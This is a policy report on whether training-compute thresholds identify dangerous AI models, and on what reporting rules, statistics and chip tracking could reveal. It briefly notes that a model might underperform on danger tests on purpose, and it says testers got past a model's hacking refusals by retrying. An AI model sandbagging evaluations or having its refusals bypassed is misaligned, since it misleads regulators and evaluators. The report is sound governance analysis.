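In 2025, Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter described three ways in which newer methods weaken the link between compute and ability. The most serious is that some FLOP contribute much more to ability than others. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model probably based on GPT-4o, scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training took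 less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have achieved almost nothing.

GPT-4o used an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so o1 would have used at most about 4.2 × 10²⁵. Both figures are above the EU threshold and below California's, so neither threshold would separate the two models, even though o1 is more capable. Part of the improvement comes from the compute o1 uses while answering, which training thresholds do not count.

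The growth of reasoning training weakens Heim and Koessler's recommendation that regulators count only pre-training compute. They reasoned that later stages usually added about 1% to the total and were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. A year later, Epoch AI reported that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. If reasoning training used 10% as much compute as pre-training, one more tenfold increase would make the two equal.

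Training-compute thresholds can also miss compute that contributes to a model but isn't counted in its total, such as the compute used to train the large model that a distilled model imitates. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the model it imitated and took 3% as much compute to train. The 97% figure comes from ordinary language tests, so it shows that distillation can transfer ability with little compute, but not that it transfers dangerous abilities equally well.

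The last problem is that tools added after training, such as web search and coding software, make a model more capable without adding any training compute. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, makes a general model much better at programming by giving it access to files and other software.

Google DeepMind has to comply with the thresholds, so its writers have an interest in the debate. Even so, the article does not call for abolishing the thresholds. It argues that compute can still help identify models that deserve scrutiny, but may become less reliable even for that.

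### What experts think

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average scores on compute thresholds show support for a limited role:

| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Compute thresholds should not be used alone to judge whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
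| If a model exceeds one, its developer should do further risk assessments | 0.97 |
| They should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should be defined by training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

Of all the statements in the survey, the experts disagreed most about whether to define any thresholds by compute. Thresholds based on abilities had much more support (an average of 1.13), but the experts also agreed (1.21) that the limits of current tests make such thresholds hard to set and apply.

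Survey respondents who worked in the private sector slightly opposed using compute to select systems for scrutiny (−0.17), while other respondents favoured it (0.79). Companies would bear the cost of scrutiny, though they may also know more about how weakly compute predicts risk. The survey was in September and October 2024, just as reasoning models were arriving, so opinions may have changed since.

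### Persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues measured one potentially dangerous ability, political persuasion, in the same way across models of very different sizes. Most of the almost 77,000 British adults in their experiments discussed a political issue with an AI model instructed to change their minds. The researchers then compared these participants' opinions, on a 100-point scale, with those of a control group.

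Across 17 models spanning four orders of magnitude in compute, each tenfold increase in compute added about 1.6 points of persuasion. The effect was similar, at 1.8 points, among open models that the researchers fine-tuned uniformly. Among models that companies had fine-tuned with their own methods, there was no reliable relationship (0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 1.9).

Four results from one of the experiments make it possible to calculate recall and precision with real data:

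| Model | Estimated training compute | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 11.8 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10.5 points |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 9.1 points |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 8.6 points |

Suppose a model counts as dangerous if its effect exceeds 10 points. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP flags GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, only one of which is dangerous, and misses the newer GPT-4o, so recall and precision are both 50%. A threshold of 10²⁵ flags all four models, which raises recall to 100% and leaves precision at 50%. If the cutoff for danger is 9 points instead, the 10²⁶ threshold has 67% recall and 100% precision.

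Four models are far too few for a general conclusion, and the compute figures are outside estimates. The estimate for GPT-4.5 relies on remarks by industry insiders, and GPT-4.5 is not among the three models publicly known to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. But the two versions of GPT-4o have the same estimated compute and still differ by about three points, which is as much as the overall trend would predict from a hundredfold increase in compute.

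The researchers also made a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, much more persuasive by having it write at least 12 possible replies at each turn and using a second model to pick the most persuasive one. This raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, similar to that of the older GPT-4o, which was trained with about 50 times as much compute. However, the second model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the improvement depended on a large model.

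These results measure ability, not actual harm. The participants were paid, and their conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A real propaganda campaign would first have to get people to talk to the model.

### Hacking

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open and closed models on hacking, which is closer to the dangers lawmakers had in mind. AISI gave the models the same 70 tasks, ranging from simple exercises to problems that normally require an expert. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. By the simplest count, DeepSeek V4-Pro's training compute was 3% below the EU threshold.

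DeepSeek V4-Pro did less well in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the leading models for hacking. Another open model, GLM-5.2, got about as far as Opus 4.5.

Whether DeepSeek V4-Pro is a dangerous model that the EU threshold misses depends on how capable a model must be to count as dangerous. If Opus 4.5's results on the 70 tasks are enough, V4-Pro is such a model, assuming the simplest count is the right one. AISI observed some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If a model must reach their level to count as dangerous, neither open model qualifies.

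Two models with equal scores can also pose different risks. Anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards, and its developer cannot monitor users or withdraw the model. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, but AISI got past the refusals by trying again. A long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $1 with V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Opus 4.5. However, the simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

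AISI tested these two open models because they were likely to be the best at hacking, so the results cannot show how common such models are below the compute threshold. The comparison shows how far open models lag behind closed ones in time, but it does not show how much compute a given level of hacking ability requires because it includes no compute figures.

### Specialised biology models

General-purpose thresholds miss almost all specialised biology models, such as AlphaFold 2, because these generally need far less training compute. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute is a suitable trigger for these tools, because data quality matters more and a threshold low enough to catch them would cover very many developers. The revoked US executive order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and as of July 2024 only one model was estimated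 to exceed it.

According to BISI's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open source. So about one in seven of the best-performing tools has high potential for misuse and is fully open source. Only 3% of the 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards.

A rating of misuse potential is weaker evidence than a test. It does not show that a tool would help someone without laboratory skills, or that anyone has used it to cause harm. Defenders of thresholds can reply that the EU's rule covers only general-purpose models, so specialised tools are a matter for other laws. Whether those tools are counted affects a threshold's recall, the share of dangerous models it catches. If a threshold catches 8 of 10 dangerous general-purpose models, its recall is 80%. If 10 dangerous biology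 tools, all below the threshold, are also counted, its recall is 40%.

### What other triggers would need

Every alternative to compute needs data of its own:

| Trigger | Data needed | Models it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer's FLOP total | Efficient, distilled and specialised models |
| Danger tests | Results of the same tests on every model | Models with untested dangers, or that underperform on purpose |
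| Effective compute (FLOP adjusted for efficiency) | FLOP totals and an agreed performance measure | Models with dangers unrelated to that measure |
| Number of users | Usage figures, including for downloaded copies | Unreleased models and those with few users |
| Developer's revenue | Company accounts | Models from developers that earn little |

Tests for dangerous abilities come closest to measuring what regulators want to know, but they are the hardest to do well. A model that fails a test may still have the ability, since a different prompt or better tools might have brought it out. Outsiders also need access to closed models to check a developer's results.

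Revenue is much easier to check, at least for companies that publish accounts, and regulators can know it before training begins. But it describes the company rather than the model, so a developer that gives its models away may earn little from them however dangerous they are. Adding a revenue requirement to a compute threshold, as New York's law does, can reduce the burden on small companies, but it cannot raise recall.

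A rule can catch a larger share of the riskiest models if it covers any model that meets at least one of several criteria. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), for example, assigns each model to the highest risk tier that any criterion indicates, so low compute cannot cancel out a worrying test result. According to Transformer, some versions of the Californian bill SB 1047 also covered models with abilities similar to those of models above the compute threshold. Someone would still have to test models below the threshold to find the ones with such abilities.

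*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes keeping compute as the trigger because tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of. Broad ability tests would be used to adjust the threshold over time, which would require fewer tests than examining every model. But regulators would need results from models on both sides of the threshold to set it well.

### The missing test results

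Nobody has published results from the same danger tests on a random sample of models above and below the thresholds, along with each model's actual training compute. With that data, anyone could decide which test results count as dangerous and calculate the recall and precision of any threshold.

Researchers could test every model above the threshold but only a random selection from each range of compute below it, then weight the results by the number of models in each range. If 5 of 50 models tested in a range were dangerous and the range contained 200 models, it would probably contain about 20 dangerous ones. Testers would need to use each model as a skilled attacker would, with tools and fine-tuning. They would also need to report results with and without safeguards so that readers could distinguish a model's abilities from the risk it poses. Specialised biology models would need their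 own tests.

Researchers can already do much of this for open models. Mertens and colleagues had compute estimates for 809 models, and Hackenburg and colleagues showed that the same test can be given to models trained with widely different amounts of compute. For closed models, researchers would also need the developers' compute totals and permission to test without the usual safeguards. They would have no complete list to sample from, since companies do not announce every model they use internally.

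## What could reporting rules and official statistics reveal?

Reporting rules could give governments most of the missing counts, because chipmakers, cloud companies and developers already keep them, but much less would reach the public. Among the main AI laws, only the EU's AI Act requires developers to report how much compute they used for training, and those reports are confidential. California, New York and Illinois regulate developers that exceed a compute threshold but do not require them to disclose how much they used.

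| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Must companies report compute? |
|---|---|---|
| US proposal of 2024 | Apparently never took effect | Not in the rule's own list of questions |
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, to the European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | No, but the regulator could ask |
| Illinois audit law | Starts in January 2027, audits in 2028 | No, but the regulator could ask |
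| Federal bills | Pending | Depends on the final text |
| White House accord | Auditors due by 31 December | Standards still to come |

### The American proposal of 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security came closest to a general reporting system in September 2024, when it published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). Companies in the United States would have had to email the bureau every quarter if they were carrying out a training run above 10²⁶ operations, or if they were acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with fast links between its machines and a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second. The rule would also have covered companies that planned to do either within six months.

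A cluster of about 100,000 H100s reaches that speed in 16-bit operations, and one of about 50,000 reaches it in 8-bit operations. The proposal did not specify which precision to use.

After each notification, the bureau would have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. The executive order behind the rule called for reporting the location and total computing power of each cluster. But the rule's list of question topics, which covers training activities, security, ownership of the finished models and safety test results, does not include a compute figure. The bureau could have added one, since the list was only a minimum.

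The reports would have given the bureau a count of American training runs above 10²⁶ operations and a list of the largest American clusters, both of which outside analysts lack. They would have been less informative about who used the clusters. OpenAI rents nearly all of its compute, so the companies it rents from would probably have filed the cluster reports. A company could also have stayed off the list by building several smaller clusters or using slower links.

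The public would not have seen these answers, because the bureau planned to collect them under the Defense Production Act, which forbids publication unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. The bureau had sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024, before it proposed the rule.

The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. Two months later, President Trump revoked the executive order that the rule was meant to carry out.

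### What the EU collects

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission two sources of compute figures. Developers must notify the Commission when a model crosses the EU threshold and include a compute estimate. They must also keep technical documentation on their general-purpose models and provide it to the Commission on request. Annex XI requires this documentation to state the computational resources used for training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption.

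The documentation may be more useful than the notifications, because the duty to document also covers models below the threshold. With both, the Commission could calculate how many models would exceed a different threshold, or check how well outside analysts estimate compute.

A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence does not need to keep this file unless the model poses systemic risk. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an open model whose compute is within a few per cent of the threshold on the simplest count. If its developer concludes that the model falls just below the threshold, the Commission may receive neither a notification nor a file to check that conclusion against.

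The public will see little of this, because the Act protects trade secrets and the Commission's list of systemic-risk models need not show their compute.

### State laws that use compute but do not ask for it

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a transparency report for each new model. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the transparency report gives the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and a summary of risk assessments. The law does not require a compute figure in the framework, the transparency report or the confidential reports of safety incidents. Developers can redact trade secrets from what they publish.

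An outsider therefore cannot tell from these documents whether a developer has left out a model that the law covers. California may address this problem. By January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, and it must consider whether people other than the developer could verify who is covered.

New York's governor signed a text replacing the law's original terms in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires much the same documents as California's law, and neither law requires compute figures. New York's adds a public list of large frontier developers. They must register by 1 January 2027, and registration was open by mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney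 General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The list will add a little information to what is already public. A company belongs on it only if it meets the law's revenue requirement and has trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold. The three models publicly known to exceed that threshold come from two companies, xAI and Anthropic. If a third company registers, it has probably trained such a model or started to, although some companies may register to be safe. The list will not show how many models each company has above the threshold or how far above it they are.

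New York could go further without a new law. The registration statement has to contain whatever information the state's new AI office requires, and the office may consider additional reporting or publication rules. The office could ask each company for the compute total of every model above the threshold.

Illinois has a similar register, and its agency can also decide what a registration statement must contain. The Illinois House passed the bill creating the register 110 to 0 in May 2026 (LegiScan's *IL SB0315*), and it became law in July. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028 (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). Neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

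Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and can see any material reasonably necessary to do so. The framework must cover all of a company's models above the threshold, so a thorough auditor would want to see their compute totals, but the audit report does not have to include them. The developer publishes a redacted version of the report within 30 days, and the version it sends to the state is also redacted.

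### The federal bills and the White House accord

Three major proposals on frontier AI were before Congress or in draft in early December 2026, and none has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

The FRONTIER Act has been public the longest. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) described it in July as potentially the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. By August, one of its supporters wanted to add rules on keeping models contained (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, and the regulator could make a compute total part of the application. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government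 evaluators inside AI companies, where they might be able to read training logs.

These bills are mainly about tests and the power to block models, so any compute data would be a by-product. A regulator that approves releases may also never hear about a model that a company keeps for its own use.

Two narrower proposals would supply other missing information. A House bill from June 2026 would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026)). Such reports would help measure a compute threshold's precision, but not its recall. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026)). These disclosures could reveal some of what companies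 do with models they never release, but would not measure their compute.

The White House has relied on voluntary agreements. In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The government is due to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

These companies include Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, and the parents or owners of all five developers in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users*. Their auditors could compare Nvidia's sales with the chips its customers say they have, and check how Google and Meta divide their chips between their AI labs and other businesses. They will do so only if the standards or their contracts require it.

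Even then, the results might stay private. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework for its separate, voluntary review of new models. The review reportedly exempted open models from American companies.

### Customer records at cloud companies

A cloud company knows who signed the contract, which account pays, how many chips the customer rented and for how long. Regulators could use these records to measure how much compute goes to each use, a breakdown that national estimates lack.

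In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when one trained certain large AI models. The proposal does not appear to have become a final rule. The remote-access rule of November 2026 creates a narrower check. A cloud company has to find out whether a customer's ultimate parent is in China or another listed country, because it may need a licence to serve that customer.

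Usage records can also rule out some training runs without revealing what the customer was doing. At its full rated speed, an H100 would need about 28 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations in 16-bit arithmetic, or 14 million hours in 8-bit. A customer that rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days uses 7.2 million chip-hours, so it cannot have reached 10²⁶ operations on those chips.

A customer with 60 million chip-hours is harder to classify. It would have reached 10²⁶ operations in 16-bit arithmetic only if it used the chips for a single model and achieved at least 47% utilisation. The cloud company may not know whether the customer did either.

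A customer can also divide its work among several cloud companies, each of which sees only part of it. A regulator could add up the parts if all the companies reported to it and used the same identifier for each customer. Such a system would still miss Google, Meta and SpaceXAI when they use their own chips, as well as Chinese companies that rent from foreign clouds outside the regulator's reach. If a customer rents through a reseller, the rule would have to require the reseller to report too.

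### Customs codes for AI servers

Importers and exporters already report every shipment to customs, but the product codes they use group AI hardware with ordinary processors and computers. A separate code would let customs offices count AI servers without asking companies for a new kind of report.

Almost all countries share the first six digits of these codes and revise them together every few years. The next edition takes effect in January 2028. A country can add its own digits without waiting for a shared code, as many already do for other goods. But if Taiwan, Malaysia and China each distinguished AI servers from other servers differently, analysts could not compare their records.

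The unit used to count a shipment matters as much as its code. One server may contain eight AI chips, while the Gigabyte system found in Shanghai contained 72, so a record of 100 servers could mean 800 chips or 7,200. If importers also had to state the number and model of the chips, analysts could convert each shipment into H100e without guessing from its price.

Such records would make the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian statistics much easier to interpret, because they could show whether the unmatched machines contained AI chips or were ordinary servers.

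Smugglers could still declare an AI server as an ordinary one, so a fall in declared AI shipments would not prove that smuggling had fallen. The records would also cover only the border crossing, not what happens to the chips afterwards.

### Energy registers

The EU also collects data about the buildings. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power must report to a European database every year. They give figures such as installed IT power, electricity and water use, and floor area. Officials keep the figures for individual sites confidential and publish only aggregated data.

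These data would help with estimates like Epoch AI's for OpenAI, which depend partly on whether a company's gigawatt figures include cooling. They would not show which chips a site contains. With the same IT power, a site full of GB200s has about 1.75 times as much compute as a site full of H100s, and a site that hosts websites and company databases may have almost no AI chips. A register would have to record the type and number of AI chips to remove that uncertainty.

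The EU has so little of the world's AI compute that even a perfect European register would reveal little about the global distribution. A comparable American register would cover almost three quarters of the world total.

### Why a statistical office may refuse to publish a total

Governments often publish statistics, such as an industry's total sales, based on confidential reports from companies. Statisticians first check whether anyone could use the total to work out a single company's figure. They may withhold the total when a few companies dominate the industry.

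Suppose five companies in a country hold 70, 20, 5, 3 and 2 units of compute, for a total of 100. If the statistical office publishes the total, each company can subtract its own amount and obtain an upper limit for the largest:

| Who does the calculation | Upper limit for the largest company | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Company with 20 units | 80 | 14% |
| Company with 5 units | 95 | 36% |
| Someone with no inside information | 100 | 43% |

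The second-largest company always gets the closest. Under a 15% rule, the office must suppress the total if that company could come within 15% of the true figure for the largest. Here it could, so the office publishes nothing. In general, the office suppresses a total if

total − largest − second largest < 15% × largest

In the example, the left side is 10 and the right side is 10.5. If the third company had six units instead of five, the left side would be 11 and the office could publish.

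The combined compute of the five leading American developers would pass this test. The three other than OpenAI and Google DeepMind had about 2.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, far more than 15% of OpenAI's 1.74 million. A total for the whole United States would probably pass too.

The problem begins when statisticians divide the total by region, chip type or use. SpaceXAI had about 640,000 H100e, almost all near Memphis. The office could publish a total for that area only if companies other than the two largest owners together held at least 96,000 H100e there. It would have similar trouble publishing a separate figure for Amazon's Trainium chips, since Amazon owns most of them. The bureau estimated that the 2024 proposal covered at most 15 companies, so many cells in a detailed table would have contained only one or two.

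Suppressing one cell is often not enough. Suppose a country has 300 units, split 100, 120 and 80 among three regions. If the office hides only the 100, anyone can recover it by subtracting the other two figures from the total. The office has to hide a second region's figure too, even if that figure passes the test.

The figures most useful for compute governance are the hardest to release. A statistical office would normally need a developer's consent to publish that developer's compute, because the figure covers only one company.

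Outside estimates already reveal nearly as much as the rule is meant to keep secret. Epoch AI's 90% interval for SpaceXAI runs from 8% below its central estimate to 23% above it. Withholding the official figure would do little to protect the company, and the public would have no official figure to check the estimate against.

### Ways to use data without publishing them in full

A statistical office could release company figures after a delay. OpenAI's compute more than tripled during 2025, so a figure for the end of 2024, released a year later, would have been less than a third of what the company had by then. Competitors would have learned little about its current capacity, but analysts could still have checked whether the estimate based on power or the one based on spending was closer. Delayed figures work well for questions about the past, such as the effect of export controls, but a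 regulator deciding whether to intervene in a training run needs current data.

Ranges suit the threshold question better. If each developer reported only whether a model used 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ or more, the public could count the models above each legal threshold. A broad range for total compute would be less useful. For example, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would all have fallen in a range of one to two million H100e at the end of 2025.

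Vetted researchers could also work with the full data inside a secure facility. The US Census Bureau and its partners already run such facilities for business records. Researchers apply with a specific project, swear to keep the data confidential and analyse it on computers they cannot copy files from. Staff check each result before researchers can take it out of the facility.

Researchers with this kind of access could measure how utilisation varies between training runs, or recalculate every model's compute under a different counting rule. They could publish an average or a count but probably not a table of named companies. With so few frontier developers, even an average might reveal too much about individual companies. The law that authorises the data collection would also have to allow this access. The secrecy rule behind the 2024 proposal would probably have kept independent researchers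 out.

An auditor could publish a conclusion instead of data. Illinois allows developers to require that auditors review documents on the premises, without copying them or taking notes. An auditor could still report that a company had counted its training compute correctly and had registered every model above the threshold. Readers would have to trust the auditor, because they could not repeat the calculation. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, although Illinois prohibits either from having a financial interest in the other and bans payments that depend on the result.

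Regulators can also share reports with each other. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states. This would help officials compare what a company tells different governments, but it would not directly inform the public.

### Objections from companies and governments

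Companies worry most about trade secrets, and some compute figures can reveal them. If a developer discloses a model's training compute and the amount of training text, a competitor can calculate the number of active parameters. A total for the company's whole fleet reveals much less. OpenAI has already published its fleet's power, and Anthropic has published its spending on compute. A rule could therefore make fleet totals public and keep the details of each training run confidential.

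Security is a stronger argument for secrecy. The Bureau of Industry and Security called the information it wanted to collect in 2024 "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. A file listing the location and security measures of every large cluster would be valuable to a spy or saboteur. But satellites can already photograph the largest sites, and a count of chips doesn't help anyone break in. Governments could collect the counts without putting the security measures in the same database.

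The cost of reporting looks small. The bureau estimated that companies would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year complying with its rule. At $200 an hour, that is $1 million, compared with roughly $70 million to rent the chips for one training run of 10²⁶ operations. The cost would grow if every state and country designed its own form. California, New York and Illinois already allow regulators to accept equivalent federal incident reports instead of state ones, and they could do the same for compute reports.

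In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, submitted on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to the proposal's use of compute thresholds. Doubts about whether compute predicts danger are reasonable, but they matter less for a survey than for a safety rule. A statistical office can use compute to decide which companies to survey without implying that their models are dangerous. To describe the whole market, it has to set the threshold low enough or sample the companies below it.

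Governments have their own reasons not to publish. National totals could show rivals how much computing power a country has and how quickly it is adding more, and some clusters are used for military work. A statistics office can leave out military sites and say so. The total would be less complete, but readers would know what was missing.

### How to catch false reports

Even honest reports could easily lead to chips being counted twice, as Epoch AI mistakenly did with Oracle's, if the owner and the tenant both reported them. Forms would need separate entries for chips that a company owns, rents from others and rents out.

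Electricity use provides a check on operators that report too few chips. If an operator reports 100,000 H100s at one site, those chips, with their servers and network, would draw about 145 megawatts. Cooling and other overheads multiply this by 1.1 to 1.7, so the site should draw at most about 247 megawatts. If the power company's meter shows 300 megawatts, the site has more chips than the operator reported or some other large equipment.

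An operator could still underreport its chips and pass this check. If the site is very efficient and the true multiplier is 1.1, the operator could have almost 155,000 chips and still stay below 247 megawatts. An energy register that measures IT power separately would close most of that gap. Electricity data is less helpful for detecting companies that report too many chips, because a low meter reading may only mean that some chips are idle.

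Investigators could also compare chip sales with operators' reports. Suppose chipmakers report that they delivered 500,000 chips to a country. Operators there report 430,000 in use, 30,000 in storage and 10,000 retired or exported. The 30,000 unaccounted for may be in transit, hidden or smuggled abroad. Investigators would not know which, but they would know how many chips to look for. To get a false report past both checks, an operator would need false records from its chip supplier and its power company.

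Neither check can verify how much compute a developer used to train a particular model. The developer could report all its chips and electricity honestly and still describe part of a training run as exploratory research, which the EU rules do not count. An auditor would have to examine the training logs to detect this.

Penalties also affect how far a report can be trusted. If New York added compute figures to its registration statement, a developer that reported a false figure could be fined $1,000 for each day it left the figure uncorrected, in addition to any other penalties. The daily fine alone would do little to deter a company that spends billions of dollars a year on compute.

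## What could chip tracking and inspections reveal?

Tracking and inspections could show how many newly exported AI chips are no longer where they should be. If inspectors chose chips at random, they could also estimate how common smuggling is, which nobody can work out from the known cases. Neither method would reveal who is using a chip that is in the right place.

### How the US government looks for missing chips

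The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) looks for diversion in trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own admissions and checks on buyers abroad. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described these sources to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

In an end-use check, officials confirm that a foreign buyer is genuine or that it still has the goods and uses them as declared. BIS carried out about 1,000 of these checks in 2021 across all the goods it controls, according to CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). About nine in ten took place after the goods shipped.

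The bureau is small for this job. Grunewald and Fist noted that it reportedly had only two in-house Mandarin speakers in May 2024 and that its budget a year later was $191 million. A smuggler can set up a shell company within days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) argues that even this would not fully close the gap.

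American authorities have also secretly put tracking devices in some chip shipments they thought smugglers were likely to divert, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

All these methods lead officials to chips that already look suspicious. Suppose they check 100 suspicious shipments and find that smugglers diverted 30. The rate among all shipments could be 20% or 0.2%, because nobody has checked the ordinary ones. More enforcement would not reveal the overall rate. If BIS paid for tips, for example, it would probably hear of more cases even if smuggling stayed the same.

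### Five kinds of location check

Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared ways of verifying a chip's location in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026). They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure against cheating and repeatable. Only two methods met all four criteria:

| Method | How it works | Meets all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the site | Yes |
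| Mail-in inspection | The owner posts the chip to an office | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chip on camera | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software keeps a list of the owner's hardware | No |
| Geolocation by satellite (GPS) | The chip's position comes from satellite signals | No |
| Geolocation by network | The chip's position comes from the networks it connects to | No |
| Geolocation by ping | Trusted servers time the chip's replies | Yes |

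None of the rejected methods was secure enough. This counts against CNAS's earlier proposal, which favoured mail-in checks because they were cheap. CNAS had reasoned that a short deadline would give smugglers too little time to bring a chip back from China. Video has become less trustworthy as AI has improved, and Avellar warns that an owner could show inspectors a synthetic feed.

The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of the two methods that passed. Physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping checks, so the result doesn't depend on one particular guess about costs or smuggling rates. But every scenario comes from the same model, and smugglers may respond to tracking in ways the model does not include. Feldgoise told Tavenner that ping checks have serious limitations and that physical inspections are a useful supplement,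 especially for following up leads.

### How a ping limits the distance

For a ping check, a trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a signal to the chip. The chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server times the round trip. Nothing travels faster than light, so

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 150 km of distance. Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur sends a message to a chip and gets a reply 6 milliseconds later. The chip must be within 900 km, so it cannot be in mainland China, which is about 2,000 km away at its nearest point.

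A fast reply can rule out distant locations, but a slow reply is much less informative because it can't prove that the chip is far away. Signals move through optical fibre at about two thirds of the speed of light, cables take detours and busy networks add delays. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to reply could be in China or in a data centre across town with a poor connection.

Confirming that a chip is outside China also requires a landmark server near enough to it. Confirmation is harder close to the Chinese border, where even a short delay could mean the chip is on the other side. The chip has to be running and connected, so the method offers little visibility while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, as Avellar notes. The proof of identity is reliable only as long as nobody can copy the chip's secret key or tamper with the servers.

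Recent Nvidia chips can already prove their identity this way, and developers have demonstrated the method on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Grunewald and Fist wrote that chip designers could add the feature to existing chips by updating their firmware (built-in software).

### Catching smugglers and measuring smuggling

Supporters of tracking mostly want to catch smugglers, and an imperfect method is good enough for that. Tim Fist told Reuters that BIS currently "has no idea" which chips to investigate once they are overseas (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*). Ping checks would let the agency set aside chips that are very likely where they should be and focus on the rest.

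Inspectors who want to catch as many smugglers as possible should go where they expect to find them, but to estimate the total amount of smuggling, they have to give every exported chip a known chance of selection, including the chips of companies that nobody suspects.

They can do both if they keep track of those chances. Suppose high-risk buyers have 100,000 chips and trusted companies have 900,000, and inspectors check 250 from each group. They find 20 missing among the high-risk buyers (8%) and one among the trusted companies (0.4%). That implies about 8,000 missing chips in the first group and 3,600 in the second, or 11,600 in total. Combining the samples would give 21 missing out of 500, and a misleading total of 42,000.

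### A register to draw from

Inspectors can only choose chips at random if they have a list of them. In 2023, CNAS proposed a central register of exported chips, with a duty to report when a chip is resold, destroyed or lost. It estimated that a pilot would cost less than $1 million if BIS used some of its existing end-use checks for the inspections.

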